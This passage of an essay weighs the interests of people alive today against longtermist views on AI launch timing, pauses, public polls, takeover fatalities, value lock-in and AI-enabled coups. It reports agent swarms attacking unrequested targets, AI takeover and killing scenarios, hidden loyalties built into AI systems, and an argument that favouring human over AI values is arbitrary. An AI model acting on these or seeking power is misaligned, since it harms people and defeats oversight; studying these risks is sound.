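In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the family he is carrying whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them all. They decline. Häggström observes that this driver at least asks his passengers, while AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

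Häggström asks for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't think each person should have a veto, as a patient has over her own operation, because that would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. In his later essay on Bostrom's paper, he says the minimum is consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and calls the omission shockingly elitist.

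Bostrom has answered a similar objection to his comparison with risky surgery by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and an analysis of the risks can help her make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a launch, unlike surgery, would also affect everyone who voted against it. Bostrom also expects that the real decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally optimal nor fully legitimate, which makes Häggström's complaint more pressing.

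Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause" by adopting the present-person view only for the sake of argument. If critics call the advice reckless, Bostrom can say it was never his. In the forum discussion, Bostrom granted that people may well quote the paper without its qualifications. He regards working out what a single moral view implies as normal philosophical practice. He is right about that, but this paper is more likely than most philosophy papers to be useful to a company that wants to launch an AI system.

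Even people who agree to some risk may not realise how much they are accepting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he would tolerate at most a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, and called this figure his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried a 2% risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all.

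Requiring consent for a launch but not for a delay also needs some defence. The 80-year-old woman never agreed to wait ten years, and she will probably lose her only chance by waiting. One answer is that old age, not the government, would kill her during the delay, whereas a failed launch would be somebody's doing. People who find that distinction unconvincing will think that both choices need her agreement, in which case no policy could satisfy everyone.

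### What the public says it wants

Recent American polls show very little demand for faster AI. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey of US adults, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly, and 16% weren't sure. When YouGov (2026) polled Americans for *The Economist* in early May, 71% said the pace was too fast and 2% said it was too slow.

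A poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) comes closer to describing a trade-off. It asked Americans whether companies should create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, or develop it quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that leads to mistakes. Slow development was preferred by 77% and fast development by 23%. But the question left out how long the delay would be and that respondents might die if they missed a breakthrough, and the phrase "get it right the first time" makes the slow option more attractive.

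Older people don't seem to be the keenest on speed, though they should be if people simply followed their own interest in living longer. Axios found similar answers across the generations. In a second YouGov poll, from the end of May, 28% of adults under 45 and 18% of older people were content with the present pace, and majorities in every age group thought AI was moving too quickly. Young people aren't enthusiastic about AI either. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI had cooled, most noticeably among young adults.

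These answers don't refute the claim that an early launch would be good for older people. Bostrom lists several reasons why people's wishes and interests can differ. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life would be afterwards, care about their grandchildren, misjudge their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable. People asked about "AI" in 2026 may also be thinking of chatbots and their jobs rather than superintelligence or living for 1,400 years.

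The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed US adults about more powerful AI systems. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that about two-thirds thought advanced AI developed without proper safeguards was likely (a chance of at least 61%) to cause "significant harm to humanity". This is very different from asking what risk of extinction they would accept. A fuller analysis of the survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that most people saw the benefits as good reasons to develop such systems and the risks as good reasons not to. Those who did best on a test of knowledge about AI were even more likely to see the risks as good reasons not to develop them, which is some evidence against the view that ignorance explains public caution.

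In Kruger's informal online vote, *Should we build ASI*, visitors choose whether the world should build a superintelligence with a 90% chance of utopia, including cures for all diseases and life for as long as anyone wants, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. We would learn much more from a representative survey with that question than from another poll about whether AI is moving too fast, especially if the survey varied the odds and included how many people would die during a delay. It would also have to include other countries, because the United States has about 4% of the world's population and few of the very poor people whom Bostrom expects to gain most from speed.

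Polls are better evidence of what people consent to than of what is in their interests. A patient can refuse an operation that would benefit her, and a surgeon who operates anyway still wrongs her. So even if Bostrom is right about what would benefit most people alive today, the polls provide no evidence that Americans have agreed to rapid AI development.

A government that counts only the living could therefore defend different policies. If the population had four boys for every old woman, the government would choose the ten-year delay if it added up life-years, but might launch at once if it gave priority to those with the least time left. If it held a vote, the boys would be too young to take part, and an old woman might vote to wait because one of the boys is her grandson.

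## Pauses and slowdowns as policies

By December 2026, proposals for slowing AI down ranged from a six-week delay to a worldwide ban with no end date. People on all sides speak of "everyone" or "humanity", which could mean those alive today or everybody who might ever live, so we often can't tell from their wording which group they have in mind.

### From six weeks to no end date

According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They do seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help the world build it safely. If those geniuses have yet to be born, many of today's adults would die before superintelligence was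 built.

The book's title is a warning to people alive today, and anyone who accepts it has reason to support a ban, whether their concern is for those people or for the long-term future. Bostrom's comparison between launching now and never launching favours a launch only if the chance of extinction is below 97%, and Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain. When the risk is lower, the two concerns lead to different conclusions about the ban. Someone who counts only people alive today, and puts the risk at 20% and falling by a tenth each year, would want to wait about 11 years, so she would oppose a treaty that might last for 60.

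Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks for much less. Earlier in 2026, Häggström had criticised him for insisting, in an essay that ended "We have no time to lose", that the only way to go was forward. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was arguing that companies must slow down. One reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. Another was that, during the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

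Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. He calls this "pacing the frontier", which was also the title of an open letter that July. His reasons mostly concern people alive today. He hopes AI will cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The prospect of such cures is also a reason to hurry, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

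Both companies have already delayed some work. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal.

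UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects continue. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models' capabilities. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

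A few hours after his second essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, with the limits rising as safety methods and human abilities improve. In People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this promise suits a longtermist better than someone who counts only people alive today, because without superintelligence, people alive today would probably lose their chance of very long lives. But if a system just below the limit could work out how to stop ageing, they would have much less reason to hurry to build more capable ones, and both views could support the limit for a long time.

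Eli Lifland wants to go much further than either company. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

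### What a year or two has to achieve

We can use the timing model from earlier to calculate how much a slowdown must reduce the risk from AI to break even. The table gives this reduction in percentage points. It assumes that people alive today die at the actual rate of 0.76% a year, that a successful launch gives them 1,400 more years of life on average, and that humanity faces a background risk of 0.1% a year until the launch.

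| Risk without a slowdown | One year, people alive today | One year, longtermist | Two years, people alive today | Two years, longtermist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.68 | 0.10 | More than the whole risk | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

The required reduction shrinks as the risk grows, because people who die during the wait would have had less chance of benefiting from a launch. To be worthwhile for people alive today, a two-year slowdown has to remove at least about a twentieth of a 20% risk, or about a quarter of a 5% risk. If Amodei is right that the time could "greatly reduce" the risk, the reduction would be large enough in either case, and both views support his slowdown. If the risk is 1%, a longtermist could still support a two-year slowdown, but someone who counts only people alive today could not.

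Lifland doubts that companies are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He may well be right, but a slowdown can be worth having even if they still don't know how when it ends, and his doubt is a reason to want a longer one.

The gap between the two views grows with the length of the delay. If the starting risk is 20%, a ten-year delay has to cut it by 5.6 percentage points to benefit people alive today, or somewhat more because their risk of dying rises with age, but by only 0.8 points to satisfy a longtermist. A fifty-year delay has to cut the risk by 4.1 points to satisfy a longtermist, but it would leave people alive today worse off even if it removed the risk entirely, because so many of them would die before the delay ended.

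The timing of a slowdown also matters. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying AI models to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. Bostrom would wait longer still, until researchers have AGI itself to study. In one of his scenarios, the risk is 20%, and a year of research before AGI lowers it by one percentage point. That is enough to justify a one-year slowdown at the real death rate, but the 2.5% rate that Bostrom uses requires about two points. Research in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives lowers the risk by about ten points, which is more than enough at either rate. Both views should therefore prefer a late pause to an early one of the same length, provided that somebody can still impose it then.

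Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. About 340,000 to 510,000 people die in two or three days. At a 20% risk, the delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk by about 0.004 percentage points, and for a longtermist if it lowers it by about 0.0005 percentage points. Moving a hundred engineers to safety and security might plausibly achieve that, although nobody could measure the reduction.

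The waiting periods matter more because they apply to one model after another. If Anthropic kept its waiting period at 14 days while AI did more and more of the work of building AI, Lifland predicts that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If the law also delayed superintelligence by five months, it would have to lower a 20% risk by about 0.2 percentage points to justify the delay for people alive today, and by about 0.03 points to justify it for a longtermist.

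### Who does the pausing

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who imposes them. A developer with a lead can use some of it for extra precautions, which he finds relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is very clear by then, the competitor might agree to stop too. But a lead of a few months allows only a short pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

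This is a problem for his own proposal. If every American company slowed down together and China did not, they would probably lose their lead before gaining the year or two he wants. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and strengthening protection against model theft. Without these measures, his proposal would work only if China slowed down too.

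Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has paused. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing to sell shares to the public. The blog concedes that companies face legal risk for false statements in such filings, so some delay probably did occur. Amodei's remedy is to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praises this commitment but argues that the companies haven't fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

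A government moratorium could last longer and bind every company in the country. It could also last too long. Bostrom thinks it would be harder to lift if politicians owed it to a mass movement against superintelligence itself than if officials had imposed it for practical reasons. A government could instead let companies proceed once they met safety standards, but it might struggle to define sensible criteria precisely. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees that they should have this power, but he expects disputes over how to use it because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development.

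An international prohibition is the only one of the three that could plausibly last for the decades a longtermist might want. If it covered everyone, no careless developer could take the lead. But development also couldn't continue anywhere, so Bostrom thinks a prohibition would be the most likely of the three to become permanent. He considers a more limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time, and inspectors verify that their biggest data centres are idle. This could provide Amodei's year or two, and both views could support it.

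In September, neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed keen on a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Scott Alexander has asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* repeats the question. Amodei gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. The first reason no longer applies if everyone pauses. The second is a strong reason for people who would otherwise die before the benefits arrived, but a longtermist can wait for them. The third is a reason to end the pause eventually, but it doesn't settle how soon.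 If Amodei still opposed a universal pause despite a substantial risk of catastrophe, his argument would probably rest mostly on the interests of people alive today.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Several would make catastrophe more likely, so they count against a pause on both views. As noted earlier, a pause could hand the lead to less careful developers. A pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where there might be more interest in destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment research. Such a pause could also make it easier for a small group to seize power, which would harm people alive today and could harm everyone after them for much longer.

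Pausing AI development could also let unused computing power build up. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, with less time to notice problems than if they had advanced steadily. Suppose a two-year pause lets researchers cut the risk from 20% to 18%, but the leap adds one point back. The net reduction of one point is slightly too small to justify the pause for people alive today, but it is about six times what a longtermist requires. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose partly avoids this problem because it covers computing infrastructure and research on algorithms, but it would give governments far more to police.

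For people alive today, a permanent ban would be hardly worse than an eighty-year pause, since nearly all of them would die during either. A longtermist would consider the ban much worse, because it could lose most of the future's expected value, while an eighty-year pause would lose about 8% at a background risk of 0.1% a year.

A state powerful enough to enforce a worldwide ban could also become a lasting tyranny, which would harm future generations more than people alive today. So the ban that could give longtermists enough time is also the one most likely to lead to the outcomes they fear. A short pause needs less enforcement and gives a temporary authority less time to become permanent.

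The economic costs of a pause would fall mainly on people alive today. Bostrom worries that a pause could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. A few years of lower incomes hardly matter over a million years, unless they cause resentment that leads to a war with lasting damage.

Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do harm. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them. A pause that comes too early could also make people less willing to accept another one later, when it would do more good. This is a reason for caution about Lifland's advice to pause as soon as possible, though if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, a pause now may no longer be too early. Bostrom notes that a failed campaign could also do some good, for example if governments offered more money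 for safety research instead.

### Ten more years of cancer

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects to pausing on grounds that many longtermists might share. He argues that only an unreasonably radical longtermist would delay a cure for cancer by ten years for a very slight and speculative reduction in existential risk. He thinks the same of pausing AI if a pause would barely change the risk. Barnett accepts that the distant future matters a great deal, but he thinks we need a strong and concrete reason to delay something clearly good, because our predictions get worse the further ahead we look.

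Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so delaying a complete cure by ten years would lead to about 100 million deaths. On the present-person view, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 1.2 percentage points. For a longtermist who uses the lower of Greaves and MacAskill's population estimates, lowering it by one in a million would save as many lives in expectation. Barnett is therefore right that some longtermists would have to accept the delay for a tiny reduction in risk, at least if they just add up expected lives.

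People who want a pause mostly reply that it would reduce the risk a lot. Amodei expects two extra years to help a great deal, and Lifland thinks that many years could make the risk very small. If ten years of slowdown halved a 20% risk, it would easily be worthwhile both for people alive today and for the long-term future, even though it would delay benefits such as a cure for cancer. Barnett's argument doesn't apply to such a pause, because he objects only when the expected reduction in risk is small. The disagreement is then about how much safety researchers could achieve in the extra time.

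His point about prediction also applies to some parts of the longtermist case more than others. Judging whether AI might kill everyone in the 2030s requires looking no further ahead than judging whether it will cure cancer in the same decade. The uncertainty is about how long and how good the future would be if we survived. That uncertainty would have to reduce the expected number of future lives by a factor of about 12,500 before people alive today mattered as much as future people.

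But when we expect a pause to change the risk by only one in a million, we have little idea whether it would raise or lower it. A slightly larger stock of unused chips, or one careless company that gained a month on its rivals, could outweigh the benefit. A longtermist can't justify such a pause by pointing to the size of the future, because a larger future increases the harm from raising the risk as much as the benefit from lowering it.

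## Loss of control that people survive, and values fixed for good

In the models in the last few sections, an AI catastrophe mostly means that everyone dies. But AI systems could also take power and leave many people alive, or people could stay in charge and make bad rulers or bad values permanent. For someone who counts only people alive today, these futures range from dreadful to quite pleasant. Many longtermists think these futures could be nearly as bad as extinction.

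### How many people a takeover would kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a scenario in which AIs that flagrantly defy their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people now alive would die, in expectation, with a 25% chance that everyone would. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

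The largest danger Greenblatt sees is industrial expansion. AIs that built factories and power stations as fast as they could might boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for materials, killing people as a by-product. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. An AI that cared even slightly about human survival might accept that delay and use of resources, and so might one that expected other civilisations to compensate it for keeping us alive.

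He puts the chance of some such motive at about 85%. He also sees roughly a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for example because several AIs were racing each other or an AI never got round to such a low priority. Overall, he gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. AIs that actively wanted to kill people, or to alter them beyond recognition, add about 4 percentage points. Killing during the takeover, which might help an AI win or keep power, adds about 5. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the expected death toll across all cases to about half of humanity.

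*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* quotes a similar estimate from Paul Christiano, who says that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people and that we should strongly avoid one.

Several commenters under a forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* were more pessimistic. One compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. She spends her whole fruit budget on peaches instead of setting aside 1% for apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with people in it, other things equal, and still find a better use for the Earth. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would set aside a tiny share of its resources however rich it became. He said even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter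 thought this fitted humans better than AI systems.

Another commenter expected the killing to come earlier. People might launch missiles at an AI only slightly smarter than humanity or build a rival to it, and a deadly virus would remove that threat. Leaders of human coups usually avoid massacres because they want people to rule over, but an AI might not want that. Greenblatt answered that an AI that took power gradually might have nothing to gain from mass killing at any stage, and that killing people early would risk a stronger response. Both accounts seem possible, and we have hardly any evidence about what such an AI would want.

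### When survival is enough

Greenblatt doesn't think these disagreements should change what most people do. He says it should matter little whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people. This is reasonable advice for a longtermist, who would want to prevent a takeover in either case. But the difference could matter a great deal to someone who counts only people alive today and is deciding how long to wait for superintelligence.

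Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and a successful launch would give people another 1,400 years of life. In the earlier timing model, with the real death rate of 0.76% a year, how long it is best to wait before launching depends on what a takeover would do to people.

| What a takeover does to people now alive | Best wait for them |
|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 11 years |
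| Kills half, and the rest live out ordinary lives | 11 years |
| Kills nobody, but everyone lives an ordinary life | 11 years |
| Kills half, and the rest live another 1,400 years | Under 5 years |
| Kills a tenth, and the rest live another 1,400 years | No wait |

A longtermist who thinks any takeover would lose the whole future should wait 29 years in every row. For people alive today, surviving a takeover hardly changes the calculation by itself, because nearly everything they hope to gain lies in the extra centuries. The calculation depends much more on whether the AI would let them have the life-extending medicine. An AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people could easily provide it, so if Greenblatt is right about how few resources kindness would take, the last two rows are not far-fetched. The gap between the two views' launch dates would then be wider than when we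 assumed that a catastrophe kills everyone.

These figures measure only years of life, and people might hate living under an AI's rule. Greenblatt notes that survivors could suffer fates as bad as death or worse. An AI that acted on weak preferences might also have several, and one commenter pointed out that it could want to make the Earth more beautiful or productive in a way that killed everyone.

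For a longtermist, how bad a survivable takeover is compared with extinction depends on where they expect future people to live. Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate counts only lives on Earth. If an AI took the rest of the universe and left us the Earth, most of those lives could still happen, as long as the AI kept leaving us alone. But most of the value in their higher estimates comes from settling space, and the AI would control nearly all of space. Greenblatt expects the AI would make much worse use of it than people would.

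### A future that belongs to AIs

Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, questions that last assumption. If an asteroid killed everyone, another civilisation might never arise to replace ours, whereas AIs that killed everyone would probably build their own. Total utilitarianism gives humans no special weight. AIs would try to satisfy their own preferences whether or not those matched ours, so alignment would mainly change whose preferences the future served. Barnett concludes that alignment work may be roughly neutral for a utilitarian longtermist.

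He considers two ways aligned AIs might still lead to a better future. One is that they might be more likely than unaligned AIs to be conscious, but he sees little reason to think so. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so consciousness may arise in many kinds of sophisticated mind. An AI that spent its life making paperclips might enjoy making them.

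The other possibility is that people would use aligned AIs to create more happy beings. Barnett thinks this is more plausible but still weak, because few people are total utilitarians. Most people spend their money on themselves and their families, and many want to preserve wild land that a utilitarian might prefer to fill with data centres running conscious minds. AIs trained on human writing would probably absorb many of our moral ideas, and Barnett thinks they could be more utilitarian than we are. Christiano had earlier suggested a less favourable comparison, an "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe", but Barnett replies that even an AI with goals like that could have experiences that matter.

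A researcher who works on preventing takeovers replied that Barnett had focused on the wrong source of value. The researcher argued that most good lives in the far future would be created deliberately, and that the people who wanted to create them could be a minority. If 10% of people wanted vast amounts of computing power to create flourishing minds, and the other 90% competed for status through things like land on Earth, the 10% could buy most of the computing power cheaply because hardly anyone else would want it. Barnett asked why unaligned AIs would be any less likely to create good lives on purpose, and the researcher gave no firm answer.

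Another argument from the same researcher seems harder to answer. If people keep control, they can later create AIs with values they have thought about carefully and hand over as much power as they like, whereas AIs that had seized power might never give it back. So a longtermist has reason to oppose a takeover even if they have no idea whether AIs would use the universe better than we would. The argument depends on people using the extra time to think, and on nobody preventing them from changing course.

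A longtermist who adds up lives can be neutral about an AI takeover only if the futures with and without it have almost exactly the same expected value. If an AI civilisation would be 99% as good as ours, the missing 1% is equivalent to a trillion lives on Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate, more than 100 times the number of people alive today. If it would be 1% better, then by the same arithmetic the longtermist should let the AIs take over. Many longtermists would reject that conclusion, which suggests that they also care about people, or about humanity, in ways that total utilitarianism leaves out.

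In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett argues that, from an impartial perspective, privileging human values over AI values is "largely arbitrary and baseless". He thinks many people who favour long delays really want to preserve the human species for its own sake. Someone with that aim might delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die in the meantime. Barnett rejects this as a form of discrimination by species.

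If Barnett is right, alignment would be clearly valuable to people alive today, because it protects them, but of doubtful value to an impartial longtermist. People usually expect longtermists to have the stronger case for it. Barnett supports alignment work mostly for the sake of living people, and he opposes long delays for the same reason. He thinks a delay would probably harm people alive today if the risk of extinction or something similar is below one in three. But a figure like that comes from comparing launching with never launching, not with waiting a few years. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could be worthwhile if it made AI much safer, though he doubts that it would.

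### How values could last for millions of years

People can hand power to better successors later only if nobody has made the existing arrangement permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to keep an arrangement in place for at least millions of years.

A government that wanted to last that long would need an exact record of what it stood for. Written records leave gaps. For example, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology, and they didn't leave enough detail for us to work it out. An AI that had spent years learning a founder's views could answer such questions, and an identical copy could give the same answers a million years later. Computers can protect the record by storing several copies of each piece of data and using the version that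 most copies share. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies in many different places would protect the record from earthquakes and fires.

The government would also need someone to carry out its founder's wishes. Governments now rely on officials and soldiers, who have wishes of their own. AI systems could do their jobs, and engineers could test those systems beforehand in a huge number of simulated situations. If the systems' values might drift as they learned, the government could regularly reset the systems. For a difficult decision, it could consult a fresh copy of the original AI, or have several copies with slightly different training vote.

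Finally, the government would have to survive its enemies. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. A government with unchallenged control of the world's economy and armed forces would have no foreign enemies. It could use AI to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or escaping into space. Finnveden and his co-authors think that only an alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable energy or some upheaval in the universe would be likely to end such a government against its will.

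They claim only that this would be feasible, and they give reasons for doubt. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AI values are too, new experiences could change them without anyone noticing. AIs that thought freely about ethics might also reach similar conclusions whatever views they started with. In that case, a government could keep unusual values only by banning such thinking. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its writer's case for the importance of this century and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

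History also seems to count against the possibility of very stable governments, since none has lasted anywhere near that long. The three co-authors reply that AI would remove most of what has brought governments down. They cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, other people end most dictatorships well before old age would, and a dictator with AI soldiers and officials would have much less to fear from them.

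The biggest obstacle may be getting so much power into one institution. In the main version of the argument, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it, which is hard to imagine today. But AI could make wars and technological upheavals happen much faster, so people might want far more stable institutions just to get through their own lives safely, even if they weren't planning a million years ahead. Once they had set up worldwide inspection and enforcement, making the arrangement last another few centuries might take little extra effort.

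This is a problem for the convergence claim, because a treaty that protected people alive today could also be the first step towards lock-in. Alignment research, which both views usually support, carries the same risk, since the better we become at making AI systems keep the goals we give them, the easier it is for someone to preserve a bad set of goals. This is hardly a reason to give up on alignment, because AIs with goals that nobody chose may end up in power if we don't learn how to do it. But longtermists do have reason to ask who will control the systems once researchers succeed.

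The two views also differ over how much permanence itself matters. Suppose an oppressive government takes over the world when the average person has 40 years left. If it has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it will last 50 years on average, and someone alive at the start can expect to spend about 22 years under it. If the yearly chance is one in a million, it will last a million years on average, and she can expect to spend all of her 40 years under it. Making the government last 20,000 times longer therefore less than doubles the harm to people alive today, while for a longtermist it makes the harm about 20,000 times greater.

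### Coups with AI soldiers

Both views give strong reasons to stop such a government from coming to power. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or projects that build the best AI.

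Even dictators now depend on other people. As the summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out, armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. Those people can refuse orders, which makes a coup harder to carry out and a dictatorship harder to maintain. AI could remove this protection in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to themselves. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use and trust. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons and break into computers.

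Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several different groups. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. People alive today would benefit from these measures within a few years. A longtermist would also want them because they make permanent rule by one group less likely.

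Preventing coups might also prevent some AI takeovers. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI's goals differed from that person's, it could then take power for itself. The commenter also said that if AI systems conquered a country and handed it to the person who ordered the coup, that would be at least some evidence that alignment was working.

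The agreement is weaker when a measure reduces one danger and increases another. Suppose that putting all advanced AI work into a single government project would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship by two. People alive today should accept the project if living under the dictatorship would be a tenth as bad for them as death. A longtermist who thinks the dictatorship would destroy 80% of the future's value should reject it. The two groups would agree if living under the dictatorship were nearly as bad as death, or if it ended so soon that it hardly affected future generations.

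### Surviving with a tenth of what was possible

Even without a takeover or a dictator, the future could fall far short of its potential. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, argues that longtermists should give this danger much more attention. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* divides longtermists' task into surviving, which means avoiding extinction and other near-term catastrophes such as permanent loss of control to AI, and flourishing, which means improving the future we get if we avoid them. MacAskill claims the two are "in the same ballpark of priority".

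His argument starts from a simple formula:

value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 16%, near the top of the range of estimates that MacAskill considers, and that the future, if we survive, will be a tenth as good as the best possible one. The expected value is 8.4% of the best possible future. Eliminating the extinction risk would raise it to 10%. Leaving the risk at 16% but making every future in which we survive as good as possible would raise it to 84%. The second gain is about 47 times as large as the first. If the risk were only 1%, it would be about 890 times as large.

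These ratios show how much room there is for improvement, but not how much anyone can achieve. With a 16% risk of extinction, making a surviving future better by one percentage point is worth as much as lowering that risk by 8.4 points. So if a budget could lower extinction risk by 0.1 points, the same money would do as much good if it improved surviving futures by only about 0.012 points. But nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a particular project would achieve even that. MacAskill thinks work on flourishing gets less attention than work on survival, but that progress is probably harder. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, he calls this difficulty the strongest argument against his position.

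An argument by MacAskill and Moorhouse supports the figure of a tenth. They argue that only a narrow range of futures come close to the best one, so a rich and peaceful future could fall far short of it, contrary to what many people would expect. One reason is that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as how many beings exist, how well they live and how society treats those without power. If there are five such factors and we achieve 60% of what is possible on each, we get only about 8% of the possible value. A free and prosperous civilisation could still make one enormous moral mistake without noticing, as many past societies did.

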